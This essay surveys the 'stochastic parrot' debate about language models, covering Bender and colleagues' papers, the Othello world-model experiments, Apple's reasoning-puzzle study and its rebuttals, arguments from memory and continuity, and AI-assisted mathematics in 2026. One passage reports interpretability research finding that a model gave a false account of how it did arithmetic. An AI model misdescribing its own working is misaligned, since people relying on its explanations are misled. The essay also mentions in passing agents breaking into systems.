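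The paper is about risk, and much of it concerns training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Another large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people write for each other. A model trained on such data repeats its prejudices, and the model's output can end up in the training data of the next one. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document, since nobody can correct a dataset or be held accountable for it without knowing what it contains.

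"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an earlier estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, later calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high. Google had an interest in the lower figure, but it had also run the procedure itself, while the original figure was a guess from outside. The correction weakens the paper's number more than its complaint about fairness, which was that people in the Maldives, which rising seas may flood, would suffer the environmental effects of models that don't work in their language.

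The harm most closely tied to understanding is misleading fluency. When people read text in a language they know, they automatically look for intent behind it, even when there is none. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation program turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. They also cite a study in which GPT-3 wrote convincingly as a conspiracy theorist, an ability extremists could use to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary members. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, wrote on its page for a 2023 event, *Stochastic Parrots Day*, that many of the predicted harms had occurred. One of its examples was an engineer who claimed that a chatbot was sentient.

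The paper belongs with Weizenbaum's warnings about misplaced trust, and anyone who uses "stochastic parrot" to say that AI is harmless reverses its argument. But Bender and colleagues' low opinion of what language models could do affected which dangers they covered. In a passage on users who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", their example is tax avoidance, and they treat the answers as not credible, useful only as clues to what is in the training data. That was a fair description of GPT-3, but it leaves out the danger that a model will give a criminal correct instructions or carry them out. Nothing in the paper suggests that the answers could become credible if models kept growing.

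In November 2020, before the paper was published, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said that the paper ignored too much research, including work on making models more efficient. Gebru set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said that Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

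The dispute brought the paper far more readers than papers at a conference on fairness in computing usually get. A list of press coverage on a University of Washington website, titled *Stochastic Parrots*, includes articles from Norway, Japan, India and Italy published by mid-March 2021, just after the conference ended. By 2025 other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times.

### How much form can teach

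The 2020 paper won an award at the field's main conference, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, and started long arguments there. Its view never became the consensus. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. By then, several groups had studied the question through experiments and proofs.

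The best-known experiment used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported it in *Emergent World Representations* in 2022. They trained a small GPT-type model to predict the next move in about 20 million games, giving it each game only as a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

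1. The model learned to play legally. Its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.
2. To rule out memorising, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. On those missing games it still went wrong only 0.02 per cent of the time.
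3. They then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the model's internal activity and say whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. A similar probe on an untrained model was wrong about 26 per cent.
4. Finally they changed the internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as having flipped, and left the list of moves alone. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. On average it got 0.12 moves wrong, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed as they were. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach.

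Step 4 matters most because a probe can find information that a model contains but doesn't use. Here the model used its record of the board to choose moves. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could also read the board if it was trained to label pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

That is a world model learned purely from form. Bender and colleagues had written in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and that it could not be, given what the training data contain. TIME quotes Bender as saying that to expect a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". Nobody had drawn the Othello board in the training data, but every legal move depended on it, so reconstructing the board would help a system predict moves. The same could be true of Java programs, where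 the code people write depends on what earlier code does.

Othello is a simple game, though, and 20 million games is a lot of training data for it. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models nearly always named a turn that a driver could take. But the street map implied by their answers included roads that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to 67 per cent. So learning from form can produce an accurate world model or a poor one that looks accurate until something unusual happens, and researchers have to test a system to find out which it has.

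Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, of DeepMind, disputed the definition instead. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. Many meaningful words, including many abstract ones, don't refer to any object. A physics student learns what a quark is without being shown one, largely by learning how quarks relate to protons and electric charge. If a language model's internal states relate to one another in similar ways, Piantadosi and Hill say, the model has captured part of the meaning, and nobody can rule this out from how the model learned. There is some evidence that such relations form. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people with normal sight arrange the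 colours themselves.

Bender and Koller had anticipated this and called similarity between words only "a weak reflection of actual meaning". Someone could know every relation between colour words and still not know which of them applies to a ripe tomato. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how hard it is for language models to connect words to what they describe. They showed the models a few small grids, drawn in typed characters, with examples of what "left" means, and then asked about "right". The smaller models failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply what the examples showed to words it had not seen used with the grids. If a few examples are enough for a model to use a whole family of related words in a new setting, it must already have had most of what it needed. A grid of typed characters is still text, however, so Searle would have considered it more symbols,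 like those passed into his Chinese room.

In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues used proofs to study the question in programming languages where a learner can find out whether two expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. They proved that if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can build a system that treats two expressions as equal whenever they are. If values depend on context, as the meaning of "here" does in English, no procedure can do this in general. The second result supports Bender and Koller's argument about the languages people speak, but only for a learner that has to be right every time.

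In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved something more favourable to text. If a woman has a black cat, it follows that she has a cat. A speaker who avoids saying anything redundant will rarely follow "She has a black cat" with "She has a cat", just as he will rarely say "She has a cat" twice. Under that assumption, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

P(y next, after x) / P(stop, after x) = P(y next, after y) / P(stop, after y)

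A model that had learned all these probabilities perfectly would therefore encode which sentences follow from which, even with no experience of the things they describe. When Merrill and colleagues tested this idea on actual language models in 2024, the probabilities revealed entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory, apparently because real speakers repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes.

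None of this shows that a text-only model has the relation M, because a proof about entailment doesn't show that a system can tell what a speaker wants. But it does undermine the inference from "it has seen only form" to "it cannot do tasks that depend on meaning".

### From one kind of program to all of AI

The 2021 paper applied the phrase to language models, which it defined as systems trained to predict strings of text. Bender recalled in an interview with four researchers on education that developers at the time mostly used these models as parts of other systems, for example to choose the most likely wording in a transcription program. She and her co-authors felt it was risky to discuss models that write for readers. Two years later, ChatGPT had made writing for readers the normal use.

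*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a published interview, traces part of the spread of the phrase "stochastic parrot". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" within a week of ChatGPT's release. The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Supporters of AI heard it as an insult to the machines, and then people began to use it to insult each other. Bender objected to the second use because she considers it dehumanising to say that a person has no thoughts of their own. She also thinks the noun was a poor choice, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind, and prefers the verb "to parrot".

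Weil's 2023 profile of Bender in *New York* magazine introduced the octopus to general readers. In 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a public event at the Computer History Museum. The title referred to the stochastic parrot and to a paper led by Bubeck that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Meanwhile, developers had begun to train models on people's ratings of their answers, give them images and connect them to search engines and other software. As a result, many of the products that people called stochastic parrots no longer fitted either paper's definition of a language model.

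Applying "stochastic parrot" to AI as a whole makes even less sense on Bender's own view. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" doesn't name a coherent set of technologies, since it covers chess programs, protein-structure prediction and face matching as well as chatbots. The phrase describes a system that stitches words together, which a program that predicts protein structures doesn't do.

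Bender has sometimes stretched the claim herself, from what a model lacks to what it can do. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She may have meant that predicting likely words is not the same as aiming at the truth, but even that does not hold for models whose makers reward them in training for correct answers. A listener would reasonably conclude that the answers are unreliable, yet a system that gets almost every sum right is not right by chance in any sense that would help somebody decide whether to rely on it.

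### The 2026 clarifications

In March 2026 Mitchell published an essay on Medium titled "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot". She mainly distinguishes between a language model, which the phrase describes, and an AI system, which may combine a model with search, memory and other software. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, which quotes the essay, she also denies that "parrot" means repeating whole passages. A model learns which pieces of text tend to follow others and then repeats small pieces in probable orders. She says the metaphor was meant to name a mistake in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that anything fluent is intelligent.

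Mitchell's account of the mistake is right, since fluency alone proves very little, as ELIZA showed. But the essay she was defending also made a claim about what kind of process produces the text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that if Mitchell still means that models lack the operations that make up reasoning, she needs separate evidence for that claim, whatever people tend to assume about fluent machines.

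Bender followed in May with a set of "frequently unasked questions". She wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, so it makes no sense to ask whether later models have disproved it. She also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in an "extremely thin way". A model trained on captioned photographs can connect the word "dog" with something outside language, but a caption seldom shows what its writer wanted to achieve.

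The concession is consistent with the 2020 paper, which had recommended training on photographs. It is also a large one, because nearly all the leading models now accept images. But calling the phrase a description doesn't protect it from evidence, because descriptions can be wrong. "Without any reference to meaning" describes how a model produces text, and experiments like those with Othello can test whether that description is accurate.

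*🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026) is a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the 2021 definition. A chatbot with access to live timetables can report whether a train has left. Salvaggio finds this useful but thinks it changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the definition's claim that the text does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The definition also states that training data never included "sharing thoughts with a listener". Much of the internet is people doing just that, but Salvaggio answers that the data preserve the words and lose the intention behind them. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio replaces the parrot with "stochastic flocks" as a description of agents, which run many model calls together.

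### Fixed, moved or beyond testing

Bender has a good case that her definition of meaning has not changed. In 2020 she defined it as a link between expressions and intents outside language. In 2024 she was still telling interviewers that a language model handles "form only", and her 2026 remark about images applies the same definition to new systems. The exemption for models that learn from more than text was published before anyone needed it. On this view, people who say that GPT-6 has refuted the octopus argument are mistaken, because nobody made that argument about GPT-6.

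The use of "stochastic parrot" has changed more than the definition has. Under the 2020 argument, a system could understand by recovering someone else's intent, without having any of its own. The 2021 complaint was that no intent lies behind the system's own words and that nobody is accountable for them. In the 2024 interview, Bender said that people who take the phrase to mean that a model has no inner life have understood it correctly: "That's what we mean by the phrase." Grounding, accountability and consciousness are separate, and a camera might provide grounding without affecting the other two. Bender also repeated the older argument in that interview, so she was adding a meaning rather than replacing one. But a critic who loses the argument about world models can keep using the phrase and argue instead that models have no inner life. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least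 seven claims under the label and suggests that this is why people who disagree about nearly everything else can unite behind it.

Part of the argument also seems never to have been testable. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate using separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they wrote, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They deserve credit for saying so in advance, and Hofstadter's experience with chess shows that such an inference can be correct. Still, if success at any task can be taken as proof that the task didn't need understanding, no success can count as evidence of understanding.

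The definition of meaning in these arguments stayed the same, but their predictions about what models could do failed, first on an addition problem and then more generally. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is now mostly a claim that models lack minds, which doesn't help predict whether a model could design a catapult or break into a computer.

Accountability is an exception, because it can change without any change to the machine. In a 2021 footnote, Bender and colleagues suggested that one way to recognise communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation using it, is accountable for the truth of its output. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The ruling made the airline accountable for the chatbot's statements, which by the footnote's test is a sign of communicative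 intent, even though the program itself had not changed.

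## 2023 to 2026: reasoning models, agents and the continuity objections

Bender and her co-authors chose the "stochastic parrot" metaphor in 2021 to describe a program that continues text. By 2026 the leading systems worked through problems at length before answering, used other software and ran for hours on a task. Some critics responded with new tests of reasoning. Others made what can be called a continuity objection, arguing that AI lacks understanding or a mind because it works in separate steps, forgets each conversation, doesn't learn from its work or has no lasting self.

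Developers still start by training a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later stage that produces "reasoning" models, which write out their steps before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums and coding exercises, and the training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one in January 2025. To make an agent, developers add a loop in which the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command.

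### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned how far this reasoning went. They avoided standard mathematics tests, because models may have seen the answers in training, and instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

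M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might have met "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

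The *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the findings, and some critics took them as proof that the models were mere stochastic parrots. Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's best point was that a boat for three people cannot get six or more pairs across the river under these rules, so Apple had marked models down for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

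Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about 10 tokens a move, the list of moves grows like this:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens in the answer | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The limit explains failures at 13 disks, but most of the models had already failed by 9. An earlier version of the rebuttal put the limit at about 7 disks by assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out the error, and argued instead that models stop before reaching the limit, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some short answers, but not illegal moves. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came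 around the fortieth move.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. The correction was fair and left their main finding in place. They also ruled out random token choice as an explanation for the failures, because DeepSeek's model failed slightly sooner when they made it always pick its most probable token.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no answer was too long, but the model still struggled from about 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. On river puzzles that had a solution, however, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it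 sounds, since two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without anyone ever being separated from their agent. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few moves are safe. It had little trouble with a boat for two, whereas Apple's models had failed with that boat at only three pairs, so their failure was probably specific to the models Apple chose.

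Small errors add up over a long answer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its slips are independent, the chance of *T* correct tokens in a row is *p* to the power *T*. With *p* = 0.9999 and *T* = 10,000, that is about 37 per cent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gets round this by giving each move to a separate call to a language model and choosing among several answers by vote. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Independent slips probably don't fully explain Apple's result, because one model went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10. But engineers could get around the problem by checking each step.

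Shojaee and colleagues wouldn't count outside help of this kind as reasoning. They cite the Chinese room to show that somebody can use tools well without comprehension, and they compare the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. Excluding outside help is reasonable in an exam, but it is a poor way to judge danger, because companies give agents tools and the danger depends on what the agent and its tools can do together. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. That question was about capability, and models have since written complex code.

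### Good definitions and bad poems

The same month, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use concepts they could define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged this.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

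"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time at producing an example and equally often at editing one. They also misjudged roughly 27 per cent of the examples they were asked to recognise, which the paper reports as a 55 per cent failure rate because on its scale 100 per cent means guessing. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven known mainly as a reasoning model, did worse than average at editing.

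This is good evidence that passing an exam written for people doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job the exam is for. It is weaker evidence that models fail in a way people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that a person who passes the keystone questions can use the concept. But their keystone questions ask for definitions, and many students who can define a sonnet still write bad ones.

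A model's errors alone don't show how it reaches correct answers. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published an attempt to trace how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. They looked for patterns of internal activity that represent recognisable things and followed which patterns influenced which. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had found the answer in two steps, first the state and then its capital, rather than just recalling a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

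The same work found that the model picked a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. It also found that the model's description of its own working could be false. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked, it described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The findings are still direct evidence of reasoning with internal representations, and a reason not to treat a model's written working as a reliable record of its internal computation.

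### Arguments from what AI lacks

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss eight arguments that AI has no mind because it lacks something. According to these arguments, ChatGPT lacks the concept of truth, a link between words and the world, a body, justification for its beliefs, pleasure and displeasure, a world model, meanings of its own (rather than meanings people give its words) and any welfare that could get better or worse.

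Each argument needs two premises, that the system lacks some property and that a mind requires it. People who make such arguments often defend only one of them. Cappelen and Dever also point out that the reasoning can be reversed: if ChatGPT plainly understands questions, and understanding requires some further property, then ChatGPT must have that property. They start from the observation that it understands and ascribe a full set of beliefs, desires and intentions to it, which is why they call their approach going "whole hog". This only works if the observation is more secure than the premise that the model lacks the property. People outside Searle's room would also have said that somebody inside plainly understood Chinese, though Searle argues that nobody did.

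Their criticism of two common mistakes is more convincing. The first, which they call the "just an X" fallacy, is to conclude that because an LLM predicts text, it does nothing else. That is like saying a Van Gogh is just pigment in oil. The second is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a fair reply to anyone who used Apple's puzzles to deny that models think at all. But the failures are still real, and someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long procedure needs to know about them.

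Keller and Eisenmann object to dismissing AI cognition because the training goal is simple. Engineers know the hardware, the mathematical operations and the goal of predicting the next token, but still can't predict which abilities will appear. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, but it developed a record of the board. Keller and Eisenmann also want people to discuss AI cognition without treating it as all or nothing, acknowledging both the abilities and the differences from people. This fits the evidence better. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a representation of Texas to find a capital but misdescribed how it added two numbers, and a single verdict on whether it "understands" would leave out one of these facts.

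The continuity objection isn't among the eight, though Cappelen and Dever quote an early version of it. In 2023 Newport wrote that ChatGPT had "no persistent state" and "no memory of past conversations", and concluded that it was more automaton than golem.

### Working in separate steps

An LLM produces each token in a separate computation. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that an operator could stop it between two tokens, use the computer for something else and resume much later without affecting the rest of the answer. Nobody can pause an animal's brain like this, and if it did stop, the animal couldn't respond to what happened around it in the meantime.

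The best argument that this shows a lack of mind draws on the psychologist William James, who thought that each moment of experience includes some of what has just passed and some of what is about to come. Without that overlap, he wrote, consciousness would be like the spark of a glow-worm, lighting only the point it covers. If an LLM had any experience, it might seem that it could only be a series of such sparks.

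Shanahan thinks this conclusion is too quick. Each computation takes in the conversation so far and predicts what comes next, so it involves both the immediate past and the future. Nothing in the design rules out awareness of both. This answers the objection better than Turing's example of π, which dealt only with a machine's output. The argument shows only that experience isn't excluded, which is all Shanahan claims.

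This objection is an argument that AI has no mind. It implies almost nothing about what AI can do, because the pauses between a machine's steps don't change its answer. Some tasks, such as catching a ball, have a deadline, but a fast enough machine can meet it whether or not it works in steps.

### Forgetting each conversation

In *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), Natangelo, an oncologist in Milan, asks whether an AI remains the same conversation partner over time. The test requires a system to remember what matters, keep its goals, make lasting corrections to its own errors, maintain consistent views and manner, and stay in its role. The paper defines the test but gives no procedure or pass mark, so for now no system can clearly pass or fail it.

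In the most persuasive example, a user mentions a food allergy in one conversation and asks for help with meals four conversations later. A friend would remember the allergy, but an LLM recomputes everything from the text it is given. Natangelo argues that most products' "memory" consists of stored notes that software adds to that text. The software may have a note about the allergy and still fail to retrieve it when it is needed. Natangelo thinks making models larger won't fix this, because the fault is in the architecture.

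People also rely on notes, and a doctor who checks a patient's file for allergies is safer than one who trusts her memory. If the right note turns up every time, the user is as safe as if the system remembered. This version of the objection concerns a missing capability, and researchers can measure how often the system fails. Newport's remark shows how quickly such claims can go out of date. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT memory across conversations in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory system than with its own notes alone, which suggests that memory matters a great deal and that engineers can supply much of it from outside the model.

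Natangelo also says that this kind of continuity amounts to "a form of minimal consciousness". Human amnesia is a good reason to doubt that. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. Until he died in 2008, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He could still hold a conversation, do crosswords and make jokes, and the psychologists who studied him for decades did not doubt that he understood English or was conscious. So understanding a conversation doesn't require remembering it afterwards, and neither does being conscious. His case doesn't show that a chatbot is conscious, because he had a living brain and 27 years of memories from before the operation. Amnesia also limited him so much that he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

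### Not learning from experience

Unlike new employees, LLMs mostly don't get better at a job as they do it. Patel (2025) gave this as the main reason to doubt that AI would soon transform the economy. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and choose video clips for Patel's podcast. The models were reasonably good at first but never improved, and they lost whatever they had picked up about Patel's taste when each session ended.

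Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, because the skill comes from practice. Software that summarises a long session for the model has the same weakness. Patel found that a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

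The psychologist Brenda Milner had Molaison trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done it before. A chatbot with good notes has the opposite problem, because it can look up events but doesn't gain skill through practice.

Patel's objection is that AI lacks a particular ability, and Patel stated in advance what would answer it. After six months, an AI video editor should know as much about the podcast's needs as a human editor would. Patel gave this an even chance of happening by 2032. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do something similar. Greenblatt thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but considers these differences of degree. One of the forecasters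 behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, gave Patel's test an even chance of being met by the end of 2028, because AI programmers would by then be speeding up the research.

Patel made clear that the objection offers little long-term comfort. Once models can learn at work, copies of one model could merge what they have learned, which human employees can't do. A single system might then learn nearly every job at once and quickly become superintelligent.

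*A Definition of AGI*, released in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors including Bengio and Marcus, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10 per cent, including mathematics, reading, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 per cent overall, but 0 out of 10 for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues called this a kind of amnesia and warned that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be badly impaired by it. They are right that the total can mislead. It can also mislead people about danger, because a system with no long-term memory can still break into a computer in an afternoon.

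Some people base arguments about consciousness on the lack of learning. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) starts from how scientists would test a theory of consciousness. They would use the theory to predict what a system experiences from its internal workings, and compare that with what they infer from what the system says and does. If the two consistently disagree, the theory is false.

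1. Replace an LLM with an enormous lookup table that gives the same answer to every input. Its behaviour is the same, so the experimenter infers the same experiences.
2. Suppose a theory says that the LLM is conscious and the table is not. Its predictions have changed while the inferences haven't, so the theory is false.
3. Suppose it says that both are conscious, because they behave alike. Then it only restates their behaviour, and no experiment could prove it wrong.
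4. So no theory that scientists could test can count the LLM as conscious.

Hoel thinks people escape this argument because their brains keep changing as they learn, so no fixed table could stand in for one. But a large enough table could list every possible history of what a person has seen and heard, with the response that person would then give. That table would match a learning brain's responses for a whole lifetime. Unless Hoel has a reason to exclude it, the argument counts against human consciousness too. The conclusion also depends on the true theory of consciousness being one that scientists can test.

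No performance could refute Hoel's argument that LLMs lack minds, but Hoel allows that the argument might not apply to a model that learned continually. Hoel also suggests that LLMs do badly at anything new because they lack consciousness. Performance can test this second claim, which is about capability, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against it.

### No lasting self

When somebody asks whether a chatbot remembers or wants something, it's hard to say what they're asking about. The candidate for a self could be the stored model, a running copy, one conversation or the character the model is playing. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and a user can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently, leaving two versions of what happened. The strongest version of the objection is that a chatbot can't have beliefs or intentions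 because there's nobody for them to belong to.

Shanahan accepts that selfhood in such a system would be radically fractured, and tries to describe what it could be like. He arrives at something close to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which he thinks should also unsettle people's assumptions about their own selves. So the same facts can lead someone to conclude that a mind need not have the kind of self people imagine they have.

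A system with no lasting self can still pursue a long-term plan, though it's easy to conclude otherwise from this argument that AI has no mind. A company can carry out a twenty-year plan after all its founders have left, because the plan is in its documents and its staff follow them. Agents can do the same if each one leaves notes for the next, or if every copy has the same training. Patel described the agents in the Hugging Face break-in as successive civilisations for roughly this reason. Natangelo's worry that goals drift from one conversation to the next is a better argument that AI can't pursue long plans, because researchers can test it.

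### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Two years later they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Patel, the solution took 88 hours. Hundreds of smaller results came out around the same time.

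On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit applies however far you count.

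MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where two ideas looked likely to combine. Alpöge says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

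Checking matters so much at this length because even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about 1 in 24 million. The model can make mistakes, because the checker rejects bad steps and the model can try again. The million-move Tower of Hanoi succeeded in the same way. Apple's researchers may have been right that models in 2025 could not follow a long procedure without help, but this turned out to be a much smaller obstacle than "fundamental barriers" suggested.

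Nobody can yet explain the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. A critic could reasonably ask whether Claude knows why either, because the checks don't show whether it does.

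The results changed Patel's forecast. Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model and can try enormous numbers of changes. A system could therefore speed up AI research without being able to learn a job as people do, and that research might then produce AI that can. Greenblatt had made a similar prediction in reply to Patel in 2025.

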